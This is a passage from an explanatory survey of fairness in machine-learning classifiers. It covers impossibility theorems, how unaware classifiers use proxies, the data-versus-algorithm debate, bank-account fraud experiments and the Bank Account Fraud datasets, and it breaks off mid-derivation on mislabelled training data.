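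Chouldechova also works out the effect on sentencing. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk rating the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average penalties of non-reoffenders in the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If the gap is 20 percentage points and the range is two years, the difference is almost five months.

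However, the identity does not determine which of the quantities will differ. Pombal and colleagues rewrite it as a ratio between groups and use it to explain why the group with more fraud has more false positives. Their explanation holds if precision is about equal in both groups and detection is no worse in the group with more fraud. In case (ii), group B has twice the prevalence of group A but exactly the same false positive rate, because the difference in precision fully offsets the difference in prevalence.

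A similar result holds for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in every group, and the same average score for negatives in every group. They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal prevalence. A short argument shows why. Let s₁ be the average score of positives and s₀ that of negatives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so

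p = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀, or equivalently p · (1 − s₁) = (1 − p) · s₀

Two groups with different values of p can satisfy this with the same s₁ and s₀ only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can roughly meet all three requirements only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence. The theorem applies to any way of producing the scores, including human judgement.

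### The criterion that ordinary training favours

Because a classifier generally cannot meet every fairness criterion at once, it matters which one it meets when a developer trains it only for accuracy. If Y is independent of Z given X, the group adds no information about the label once the features are known. The ideal score for a person with features x is then P[Y=1|X=x]. This score is calibrated in every group, because among people with the same features, the share of positives is the same in every group.

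The previous section had a dataset of this kind, in which X = 1 was twice as common in group B as in group A but gave the same probability of a positive label in both. The ideal score is 0.5 for people with X = 1 and 0.05 for the others, and flagging everyone with X = 1 gives a precision of 50% in both groups. But the false positive rate is 12% in group A (100 of 860) and 26% in group B (200 of 770), and the detection rates are 71% and 87%. Hardt and colleagues describe the same structure with loans. If repayment depends only on wealth, and wealth differs by race, then wealth is an accurate score that doesn't seem directly discriminatory, yet its error rates differ by race. Equalising them would require a score that adjusts for race in the opposite direction, which they call "corrective discrimination".

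*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) generalises this. Its benchmark is the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. Under squared error, a score whose average loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε has an average calibration gap of at most 4√ε, so a model that comes close to the benchmark is close to calibrated in each group.

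They also prove a lower bound for the other criterion. Their *separation gap* measures how far a group's average score lies from the overall average among people with the same label. For the benchmark score, this gap is at least the average distance between a group's prevalence and the overall prevalence, multiplied by the share of the label's variance that remains once we know the features and the group. In the example, these factors are 0.045 and 0.72, and their product is 0.032, the same as the actual gap. Among negatives, the average score is 0.10 in group A and 0.17 in group B. Both factors in the bound are properties of the data, so a better learning algorithm cannot reduce them.

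More data of the same kind doesn't reduce separation gaps either. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. With more training examples, calibration by group improved, but the separation gap did not shrink. Leaving race and gender out of the model made calibration only slightly worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a sufficient standard only for people already comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in the case at hand.

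Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still have different precision in different groups at the same cutoff. If everyone above the cutoff scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in another, and the scores are calibrated within each group, precision is 60% in the first group and 90% in the second.

### How an unaware classifier can act on group membership

A classifier that does not receive Z may still treat the groups differently. It is trained to estimate the score P[Y|X], which is the mixture described in the previous section, with each group's own rate weighted by P[Z|X].

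In case (ii), that score is 59% for people with X = 1. A classifier that flags scores above 50% therefore flags everyone with X = 1 in both groups, and the two groups have equal error rates.

If we add a feature W that reveals the group completely, such as the language a person speaks at home in a place where each group has its own language, the weights P[Z|X,W] become 0 and 1. Jones and Glocker observe that a model can then learn a separate rule for each group. People with X = 1 now score 47% in group A and 67% in group B, so the classifier flags only those in group B. The false positive rate and the detection rate are both 0% in group A, but 10% and 80% respectively in group B. A classifier that received Z directly would make the same predictions.

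W doesn't have to match the group perfectly. Suppose it matches for 90% of people, regardless of X and Y. Among people with X = 1, those whose W indicates group B score 65%, while the others score 49.7%, just below the threshold. The false positive rate is then 1% in group A and 9% in group B, and the detection rate is 8% in group A and 72% in group B.

This is consistent with the proof that prevalence disparity alone leaves error rates equal. Including W among the features introduces a class-conditional difference, because W is distributed differently in the two groups among people with the same label. The proof assumes that every feature the classifier uses is unrelated to the group once the label is known. This is a demanding assumption, since a long application form or a detailed medical image is likely to contain something that is related to the group.

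Deleting proxies replaces one kind of inequality with another. If the developer deletes W, the classifier can no longer apply separate rules to the groups, but everyone with X = 1 gets the blended score again, which is wrong for both groups.

### Equal error rates on biased data

A constant classifier trivially has fair error rates, even on biased data. If it flags nobody, every group has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

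Less trivial examples use Z openly. In the dataset from the end of the previous section, X = 1 suggests a positive label in group A and a negative label in group B. A developer who flags X = 1 in group A and X = 0 in group B catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives in each group. Withholding the protected attribute makes the outcome less fair here, because an unaware classifier based on X must treat X = 1 the same way in both groups and, unless it ignores X, will have very unequal error rates across the groups.

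When a classifier produces a score, Hardt and colleagues equalize error rates by choosing a separate cutoff for each group, adding some randomness where no pair of fixed cutoffs works. Case (iii) needs the randomness because its single feature can do no better for group B than a trade-off around 50% detection and 30% false positives. The developer can match those rates in group A by flagging a random 56% of the people who have X = 1 and a random 27% of those who don't. Because prevalence is the same in both groups, selection rates and precision are then equal too, so a classifier trained on biased data meets all three criteria.

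But the method made predictions worse for group A without benefiting anyone in group B. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a firm whose overall performance depends on its worst-served group has a reason to collect better features for that group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, consider such randomisation ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness. The incentive works only if the firm can obtain better features, and until it does, patients in group A receive worse predictions.

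### Unequal error rates on unbiased data

Conversely, a model can be unfair even though the population it learned from satisfies none of the bias conditions. This can happen when the model is given Z and too little data. In case (i), 47% of people with X = 1 are positive in both groups, so a classifier with a 50% cutoff should flag nobody. Suppose the training sample contains 10,000 people from group A but only 100 from group B, 17 of whom have X = 1. There is about a 40% chance that at least 9 of those 17 are positive. If so, a model that estimates the rate separately for each group would flag everyone in group B who has X = 1, while almost certainly flagging nobody in group A. The false positive rate would then be 10% in group B and zero in group A because of chance variation in 17 records.

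An unaware model cannot go wrong in this way. Even if it has overfitted badly, it is a function of X alone, so its population error rates are equal when the groups are identically distributed. Its *measured* error rates can still differ. If the true false positive rate is 10% and the test data contain only 90 negatives from a group, chance could easily produce a measured rate anywhere between 4% and 16%.

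*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) states as a lemma that a model that makes no mistakes has exactly as much discrimination as its training data, whereas the discrimination of an imperfect model is "independent" of the data's. The claim about perfect models clearly holds for selection rates, because a perfect classifier flags the same share of each group as has the positive label. The claim about imperfect models is too strong if "independent" means statistically independent. An imperfect model can be more or less discriminatory than its data, but in case (ii) every unaware classifier that uses X has unequal selection rates because of the data.

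### The dispute over data and algorithms

These results help in judging whether unfairness comes from data or from algorithms. Pombal and colleagues found this disagreement in the field's methods as well as its theories. Researchers who repair the training data assume that the data are at fault, while those who alter the training objective or the output blame modelling choices.

Chen and colleagues give the strongest argument that unfairness can come from the data. They split each group's expected error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor. *Bias*, here a property of the model, is the error from using a type of model that cannot fit the best predictor. *Variance* is the error from the random choice of training sample. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Chen and colleagues prove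 that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it is given more information or predicts worse than the best predictor. In case (iii), for example, the lowest achievable mean squared error with X and Z known is 0.062 in group A and 0.089 in group B, so the only ways to close the gap are to predict less accurately for group A or to measure something else that improves predictions for group B.

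They therefore propose more features to reduce noise, more examples to reduce variance and a more flexible model to reduce bias. In their case studies, the accuracy of predictions about which cancer patients would die varied by as much as 20% between groups, and collecting data often reduced such gaps without a loss of accuracy. Jones and Glocker make a related point when they define dataset bias as what even a "perfect" model would reproduce, so improving the learning can't remove the resulting unfairness.

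However, this argument depends on treating accuracy on the recorded labels as the goal, which is a modelling decision. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out prejudice in the labels. One of their scenarios also supports the algorithm's critics. When noise and variance are negligible, a straight-line model may suit one group and not the other, and a different type of model would then close the gap with no change to the data.

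Hooker discusses two decisions that engineers make: how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any individual, usually by adding noise. Both decisions can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. If two models are trained on the same data and differ only in one of these decisions, that decision accounts for any difference in accuracy between them. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that repairing the data may not be enough even when a developer knows the sensitive attributes and has complete records of them, because a system may still infer them from proxies.

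The 2020 Twitter dispute, collected by the online AI magazine The Gradient, ended closer to agreement than it began. LeCun argued that data had become the main source of bias because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas older systems relied on hand-designed features that brought in their designers' biases. LeCun also argued that the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. Another researcher replied that this, too, was an algorithmic choice. LeCun later listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system.

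As a more specific counterexample, El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a face-sharpening system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look black if it minimised absolute error. He is right that the choice of error measure affects the result, because the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, but the direction he predicted is doubtful. If 70% of the faces that fit a blurry photograph have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30% have 0.3, the mean is 0.65 but the median is 0.8, so minimising absolute error reproduces the majority's brightness however dark the other faces are.

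Part of the disagreement was about responsibility. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that blaming the data excuses designers from examining their own assumptions. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is morally or legally responsible for it. A bank that trains on prejudiced labels is using biased data, but the bank chose to use those labels.

Maxim Raginsky, who studies the theory of machine learning, argued that learning depends on architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function together, and that it makes no sense to drop this view when the subject is bias. The worked tables support his argument. With a 50% cutoff, the classifier flags nobody in case (i), with or without access to Z. In case (ii), the false positive rate is 10% in both groups without Z, but 0% in one group and 10% in the other with Z. Either equalising prevalence or withholding Z removes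 the entire gap, so it is not meaningful to attribute a percentage of the gap to the data.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) nevertheless attributes 79.42% of the bias in COMPAS's output to the dataset and 20.58% to the model. The calculation compares the racial disparity in the data with the larger disparity in the tool's output. This is reasonable for selection rates, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the disparity in the labels, and the model adds anything beyond that. But a perfect predictor makes no errors in any group, so by the same reasoning, none of the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica complained about, would be due to the data.

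Pombal and colleagues tested the interaction view on bank applications. They found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the fairest models when the group was linked directly to fraud but became quite unfair when the link ran through other features. Their taxonomy covers only some of the factors that can interact. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also traces bias to the organisations that use a model, as well as to data and design. The rule that made Toronto pupils with surnames late in the alphabet wait for lessons is an example of bias from an organisation, and the joint distribution of X, Y and Z would not have revealed it.

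## Experiments on bank-account fraud

The derivations so far assume that we know the exact distributions, but a bank has only a limited number of past applications to train on, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by the time it uses the model. To see what happens in practice, Pombal and colleagues used more than 500,000 real applications that a large European bank received through its website over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two.

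### One bias at a time

With a real attribute such as age, several bias conditions tend to hold at once. The researchers wanted to choose which conditions would hold, so they made up a protected attribute and assigned every application to group A or group B. In some experiments they also added two artificial features or changed some labels.

| Hypothesis | What the researchers changed |
| --- | --- |
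| 1. Unequal group sizes alone do not threaten fairness | Random groups, with 50%, 90% or 99% of applications in group A |
| 2. Groups with more fraud have higher error rates | A fraud rate in group A two or four times that in group B |
| 3. Links between fraud, other features and the group affect fairness | Two new features that expose fraud in group B but not in group A |
| 4. Wrong labels can harm or help a group | Wrong training labels in group A only |

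The researchers generated each setting ten times, because a random step can give uneven results. They trained six algorithms on every version: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network, and XGBoost and LightGBM, which build many small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. They used 50 randomly chosen configurations of each algorithm, none with a fairness goal, and trained the models with and without Z.

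For each version, they examined the model that caught the most fraud at an overall false positive rate of 5%, since a bank would choose that one. They measured fairness by dividing group A's error rate by group B's, once for false positives and once for false negatives. As a guide, they used the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 is acceptable. The commission applies the rule to hiring rates. When it is applied to error rates, the result can depend on whether one counts errors or correct decisions. For example, if a model misses 10% of fraud in one group and 15% in the other, the ratio is 0.67 and the model fails, but it passes if one compares the fraud it catches, because the ratio of 90% to 85% is 1.06.

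### Group size

When the groups differed only in size, the models were fair on average. The theory predicts this, because random assignment gives both groups the same distribution of features and labels. But when one group was very small, the results varied widely between the ten versions, and either group could fare worse.

Rough arithmetic shows why. If the last two months contain a quarter of the applications, the test data have about 125,000, and a group with 1% of them has 1,250. Only about 12 of those are fraudulent. A model that misses 25% of fraud should miss three of the 12, but by chance it could easily miss from one to six, which is a false negative rate between 8% and 50%. The false positive rate varies less because there are far more honest applicants, but when the true rate is 5%, the measured rate could still range from 3.8% to 6.2%, which is enough to break the 80% rule. A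 model that receives Z can also overfit to the small group's 40 or so fraudulent applications in the training data.

Pombal and colleagues criticize researchers for usually testing whether a model is fair on average. A bank has one dataset, and the particular model trained on it affects the bank's customers.

### Prevalence

In the second set of experiments, honest applicants in the group with more fraud were more likely to be wrongly flagged, while fraudsters in that group were less likely to escape detection. The hypothesis that groups with more fraud have higher error rates therefore held for false positives but not for false negatives. All the algorithms showed this pattern when group A had four times the fraud rate of group B, though the gaps differed in size.

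This pattern came from the models' use of Z. Suppose the groups are equally large and have fraud rates of 1.33% in group A and 0.67% in group B. For an application to reach a score of 5%, its features must be about four times as common among frauds as among honest applications in group A, but about eight times as common in group B. A single cutoff therefore requires less evidence against people in group A, so the model catches a larger share of their fraud and wrongly flags a larger share of their honest applicants. Chouldechova's identity implies that if precision is equal and group A has twice the fraud rate and a higher detection rate, its false positive rate must be more than twice group B's.

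The ideal score based on X and Z is calibrated in both groups, yet its two error rates also move in opposite directions. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that the classifier is uncalibrated for the group, but that doesn't follow.

Withholding Z was enough to balance the error rates, as the proof for prevalence disparity alone predicts. Equalising prevalence in the training data also worked, because the group then carried no information about fraud. The error rates stayed balanced even though the test data still had unequal fraud rates. Asiaee and Aryan later proved that, in general, if only the prevalence within groups changes between training and deployment, each group's error rates stay the same for a fixed classifier, although it may stop meeting other fairness criteria. Pombal and colleagues also designed versions with the disparity in only the training data or only the test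 data. By Asiaee and Aryan's result, a disparity in the training data is enough to cause unequal error rates, but a disparity only in the test data is not.

These repairs worked so well partly because the researchers linked group membership only to the label. A real feature could therefore act as a proxy for group only through its relationship with fraud. This is unlikely to hold for groups defined by age or income.

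### Features that expose fraud in one group

For the third hypothesis, the groups had equal sizes and equal fraud rates. The researchers drew two new features from four bell-shaped distributions, one for each combination of group and label. Fraudulent and honest applications formed separate clusters in group B but overlapped in group A. The overlap represents fraudsters in group A being better at hiding.

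Both error rates were now higher in group A. A larger share of its honest applicants were flagged and a larger share of its fraudsters went undetected, as in case (iii) above with the group labels swapped. Equalising prevalence could not help because it was already equal, and withholding Z widened the gap in false positives.

An invented example shows how withholding Z can do this. Each group has 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. An invalid phone number is an equally useful sign of fraud in both groups, where 40% of frauds and 5% of honest applications have one. A suspicious e-mail address is an excellent sign in group B, where 90% of frauds and 1% of honest applications have one, but useless in group A, where 9% of frauds and 9% of honest applications do. The two signs are independent among people with the same group and label. The bank allows a false-positive rate of at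 most 5% overall.

| | False positives, A | Missed fraud, A | False positives, B | Missed fraud, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with Z | 5% | 60% | 1% | 10% |
| Classifier without Z | 9% | 91% | 1% | 10% |

A classifier that receives Z can use phone numbers in group A and e-mail addresses in group B. Without Z it can use only one of these signs, because either one alone flags all 990 honest applicants that the allowance permits. It uses e-mail addresses, which catch 99 frauds across the two groups, compared with 80 for phone numbers. Honest people in group A are then flagged for a sign that does not indicate fraud in their group, and nearly all of the group's fraud goes undetected.

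A bank that responds to unequal error rates by deleting the protected attribute may therefore make matters worse. In these experiments, the gaps in error rates were in opposite directions when prevalence was the problem and in the same direction when the features were, so their direction is a clue to the cause. It is a less reliable clue when both problems are present, as they probably are for most real attributes.

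### Wrong labels

The fourth hypothesis concerns the mislabelled rejections described earlier, a problem known as selective labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, by the same researchers, simulated retraining on such labels. For this hypothesis, they instead flipped labels directly, and only in the training data.

In one version the groups were alike, but the researchers relabelled honest applications in group A as fraud until its recorded fraud rate was twice group B's. Real fraud was so rare that this meant relabelling only about one honest application in a hundred. Half of the group's recorded frauds are then honest people with ordinary features, so a model with access to Z learns to add roughly one percentage point to the score of almost everyone in the group. In the tests, group A had more false positives, and the gap was larger than when group A's true fraud rate was double group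 B's. Since the true fraud rates were equal here, Chouldechova's identity implies that the extra false positives come with lower precision, a higher detection rate or both. For LightGBM, precision was clearly lower in group A.

Withholding Z should also fix this case, because group membership is random with respect to the features and the true labels. Real labelling errors would probably be harder to fix, because a biased process tends to mislabel people who also have features in common.

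In the opposite version, group A actually had twice as much fraud, and the researchers relabelled some of its frauds as honest until the recorded rates matched. Models trained on these labels tended to have equal error rates across the groups. The remaining recorded frauds in group A were a random sample of its frauds, so they looked like those in group B, and the relabelled ones were too few to change the data on honest applicants much. Z therefore gave the model almost no information. The label errors had the same effect as deliberately equalising prevalence, but they also removed half of the group's examples of fraud.

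### Random forests

Pombal and colleagues' best evidence that data and algorithm interact is that random forests went from being the fairest algorithm to the least fair. This happened only when the two new features separated fraud in one group, and in that setting the forests were also the most volatile. No ranking of the algorithms by fairness held in every setting.

They give no reason for the reversal, but the derivations suggest one. At each split, a tree in a random forest usually considers only a random subset of the features, so a single column for the group has less influence than in other models. The forest then behaves somewhat like an unaware classifier, which helps when groups differ in prevalence but hurts when they differ in which features expose fraud. Letting the trees consider every feature at every split would test this explanation.

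According to the caption of the paper's summary chart, logistic regression had more balanced false positive rates under prevalence disparity than with the two new features, "contrary to its counterparts", which include random forests. This is hard to reconcile with the headline result. If the caption is right, the forests' unfairness with the two new features must have come mainly from unequal rates of missed fraud.

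### The public datasets

Other researchers could not repeat these experiments because the bank's applications are private. Jesus and colleagues therefore published the Bank Account Fraud suite at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2022. It consists of six synthetic datasets with a million rows each. To create the datasets, they added noise to real applications to protect the applicants, then trained a generative adversarial network on the noisy data. This type of model pairs two neural networks: one generates artificial records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

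The five variants change the mix of groups and labels, or add two columns that make fraud easier to spot in one group. "Minority" means the older applicants in the base set, and the researchers keep the name even where the groups are equal in size.

| Dataset | Majority / minority share | Fraud rate, first six months | Fraud rate, last two months | Fraud easier to spot in the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
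| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | same | no |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | same | no |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | same | no |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | same | yes |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% | 1.5% / 1.5% | no |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | same | first six months only |

The synthetic applications resemble the real ones only moderately well. A model trained and tested on the real data caught 75.4% of fraud at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 56.0% for one trained and tested on the synthetic data. A model trained on real applications caught 37.2% of the synthetic fraud. The suite is useful for comparing methods, but the error gaps measured on it are not estimates of the error gaps in the bank's real data.

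Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models with different configurations on each dataset. On the base set, the models that caught the most fraud had a false positive ratio of about 0.3, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely as honest younger ones to be rejected. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where fraud rates are equal, but the results were more scattered, as expected with a smaller minority.

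Surprisingly, the ratio of false positive rates was about the same in Variant II as in the base set, although one group has almost five times the fraud rate of the other in Variant II and only twice the rate in the base set. This is possible because, by Chouldechova's identity, the ratio equals the odds ratio for fraud between the groups multiplied by a factor that reflects their differences in precision and detection. In the base set, the odds of fraud are 2.0 times as high in the older group, so this factor must be about 1.65 to give a ratio of 3.3. In Variant II, the odds are 4.8 times as high, so the factor must be about 0.7.

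The ratio can also stay the same while the groups' false positive rates change. If the overall false positive rate is 5% and the ratio is 0.3 in both datasets, the groups' rates are about 3.3% and 10.9% in the base set, but 2.3% and 7.7% in Variant II, because the older group is larger there and has more weight in the average. The gap falls from 7.6 percentage points to 5.4.

A more basic reason the results differ from those of the earlier experiments is that the groups here are based on age rather than assigned at random. All six datasets come from the same generator, so any class-conditional difference between age groups in the base set carries over to the variants. Variant II therefore does not isolate prevalence disparity as the random groups did, and Variant III adds a class-conditional difference to any already present. Using age groups makes the suite more realistic but harder to interpret.

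On Variant III, the two extra columns improved detection, while fairness was similar to the base set. The models did worse on the variants that change over time. Detection was lower on Variant IV than on Variant II, which Jesus and colleagues attribute to patterns in the training data that no longer hold. A simpler explanation may be that the share of frauds in each age group changed. Suppose a model catches 60% of fraud in the older group and 40% in the younger. In Variant II, 83% of the test frauds are in the older group, so overall detection is about 57%. In the last two months of Variant IV, only half are, so detection drops to 50% even if the model works as well as before within each group. The drop from Variant III to Variant V was much larger, because the two helpful columns stop being informative. The five best models on the base set were often not the best on these two variants.

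### What later studies found

The suite has become a common test for fraud detection, but later fairness results are hard to compare, partly because papers differ on who counts as old. Jesus and colleagues put people over 50 in the older group, which made up 23% of the base set. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) describes its older group as people aged 50 or more, which should be larger, but the group makes up only 4.27% of its training data. At least one of the papers must have used a different rule from the one it describes. The suite records age in broad bands, so the papers may have put the band labelled 50 on different sides of the cut. The choice also affects the bias. The fraud rate in the smaller group is 3.5 times the rate for everyone else (3.5% against 1.0%), while in the larger group it is twice the rate for everyone else. A result for one cut may therefore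 not hold for another.

The number of people a model flags matters even more. Yalcin and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers flagged older applicants 16 to 53 times as often as younger ones. In the two most extreme cases, logistic regression and random forests, the models caught almost no fraud, so their ratios come from a handful of flagged applications. After the researchers balanced the data by group and label, the ratios for ordinary classifiers fell to about 1.2. But their precision was near 80%, which is impossible at their accuracy unless about half of the tested applications were fraudulent. At the suite's real fraud rate, precision would be around 3%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from testing on a different population.

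At the other extreme, a model can have a ratio close to 1 because it flags so many people. If it wrongly flags half of the honest applicants in one group, the rate in another group cannot be more than twice as high. This matters for the most impressive result on the suite, from *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025). They trained spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells, on all six datasets. They report catching 90.8% of fraud at a false positive rate of 4.7%, with nearly equal false positive rates by age, income and employment. But they also report that the same model correctly cleared only 52.6% of honest applicants, a false positive rate of 47.4%. For four of the six datasets, the printed false positive rate of this configuration is a tenth of what the other figures imply, so a decimal point was probably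 misplaced. The paper is therefore not good evidence that anyone has solved the suite's fairness problem.

In the LightGBM comparison, the false positive ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.77 for age, but only from 0.11 to 0.18 for employment status. Studies that look only at age may be missing the largest gap in the data.

*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the base set to test counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their protected attribute had been different. The proposed model does well by this standard with little loss of performance, but it does not guarantee equal treatment of groups, which the paper attributes partly to the data. This fits the third hypothesis, where ignoring the group widened the false positive gap.

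Two later studies continue the work on wrong labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) corrects labels and can also balance the recorded fraud rate across groups. It produced fairer and more accurate models than the correction method it builds on, but did only about as well as resampling the data to equalise prevalence, the simple repair that worked in 2022. *GFLC* (2025) applies another correction method to Variant II after flipping fraudulent and honest labels at the same rate. The paper notes that earlier experiments of this kind gave almost the same results when only honest labels were flipped. This is unsurprising because fraud is rare. At a 5% flip rate, nearly all the errors are honest applications recorded as fraud, and they outnumber the correctly recorded frauds by more than four to one.

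In *Patching the Blind Spots*, a paper from eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write extra rules for an existing fraud detector. They used the five variants to test robustness and did not examine fairness. At the same detection rate, the rules raised precision by 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points on every variant and on two later periods of the base set. The researchers did not report errors by group, so their results can't show whether the gains were shared across groups. Their figures for Variants III and IV are identical, presumably because the detector uses only the suite's 30 original features, which exclude the two columns that make Variant III different.

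All of this evidence concerns applications for bank accounts, and most of it derives from one bank's data. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) studied fraudulent payments instead, using public synthetic data and LightGBM. They found substantial gaps between men and women in both false alarms and protection against fraud. Some gaps became visible only when they divided the difference between the men's and women's rates by the larger rate, because the rates were so low. Withholding gender from the models did not reduce the bias. They think other features were probably acting as proxies for gender, a possibility the 2022 prevalence experiments had ruled out by assigning groups at random.

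## Evidence from other datasets: small groups, wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues tested three suspected causes of unfairness on seven public datasets. Positives are much more common in these datasets than fraud is among the bank's applications. Five are tables: Adult (US census records, to predict high income), Compas (defendants and whether they reoffend), Crime (US communities and their violent crime rates), Folktables (newer census records, to predict employment) and German (loan applicants and their creditworthiness). The other two contain medical images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). There are eight comparisons because Adult is used twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people.

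The researchers altered the training and validation data but left the test data unchanged. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines on the tables and neural networks on the images, and repeated each experiment ten times. None of the models received the protected attribute. A "positive" label is the one that tends to benefit the person, such as a good credit risk, a defendant who does not reoffend or a patient whose illness needs attention. The main measure is the detection gap, which is the advantaged group's detection rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

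The table shows the results for logistic regression and the two image models. Group predictability is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last four columns show detection gaps in percentage points.

| Comparison | Positives in each group | Group predictability | Original data | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
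| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH, men / women | 41% / 40% | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, married / unmarried | 45% / 7% | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime, white / other | 73% / 18% | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, men / women | 31% / 11% | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, light / dark skin | 28% / 19% | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German, over 25 / 25 or under | 73% / 58% | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
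| Compas, white / black | 61% / 48% | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, white / other | 57% / 50% | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

### Small groups

Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap by 7 points or less in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Adult by gender. Adult is a large dataset, so removing 80% of the women still left more than 2,000, and the gap was only 9 points. It rose to 21 points when the rest were removed.

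A model can learn a usable rule for a group from other people's records if the features indicate the same thing in both groups. This condition probably fails for women in the Adult dataset because it records each person's family role, with separate values for husbands and wives. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has almost no wives to learn from. Removing unmarried people from the training data raised the share of their high earners that the models recognised, from 29% to 37% for logistic regression and from 35% to 51% for random forests. The models then applied the rule they had learned for married people, who are far more likely to have a high income.

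Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises the size of groups in training data. They recommend using scarce records of a disadvantaged group for testing rather than training, but warn that this does not excuse neglecting inclusion. In the fraud experiments, models were also fair on average when groups differed only in size, though results for a very small group varied widely. Some of the new results are too noisy to rule out an effect. On the German data, the original gap had a standard deviation of 13 points across repetitions, almost twice the gap itself.

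Adding records can widen the gap between groups. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) found this with Dutch census data in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*. They trained logistic regression on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, drawing 50 random samples for each number of women. As the number of women grew, the gap between the sexes widened on every measure except AUC. The same happened when they kept the number of women at 100 and added men, and they found a similar pattern with other algorithms and datasets.

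These models received sex as an input, and sex had more influence on the predictions as the groups became more equal in size. Case (ii) from the earlier sections shows how this can widen a gap. A model trained only on group B flags everyone with X = 1 and detects 80% of positives in either group. Once it has enough records from group A to learn a separate rule for each group, it stops flagging anyone in group A. This makes it slightly more accurate but widens the detection gap from 0 to 80 percentage points.

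This mechanism requires a difference between the groups that the model can learn. Zhioua and colleagues altered their datasets to vary the difference in prevalence. When 90% of one group and 10% of the other were positive, training on a small sample made the gap up to 0.38 smaller than it was with plenty of data. When both groups were 50% positive, sample size hardly mattered. In this balanced data, however, very unequal group sizes produced a larger gap than equal sizes did. A shortage of data on one group can therefore create a gap or hide one that more data would reveal.

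Zhioua and colleagues recommend AUC and the overall error rate for small or unbalanced samples because these measures change less. But a measure can be stable because it misses the harm. In the example above, the model ranks the members of group A in the same order before and after it stops flagging them, so the group's AUC doesn't change.

Adding only women with positive labels narrowed the gap. This reduces the recorded difference in prevalence, much like equalising fraud rates in the bank data, but the model's scores may then overstate women's chances. Chen and colleagues reported more optimistic results on collecting data, but these were for overall error.

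### Wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives to imitate prejudice or missed diagnoses. On Adult by gender, flipping 20% of the women's positives raised the gap from 8 to 21 points. Removing every woman from the training data raised it as much, but that deletes 32% of the records, whereas the flips change only 0.7%. Flipping all the women's positives cut the detection rate from 53% to 5% for women but only from 61% to 60% for men.

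A short derivation explains most of the pattern in the table. Let p be the true chance that a person with given features is positive, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Let q be the probability that someone with those features belongs to the mislabelled group, and f the share of that group's positives that are flipped at random. The recorded chance of a positive label is then

P*[Y=1|X] = p · (1 − f · q)

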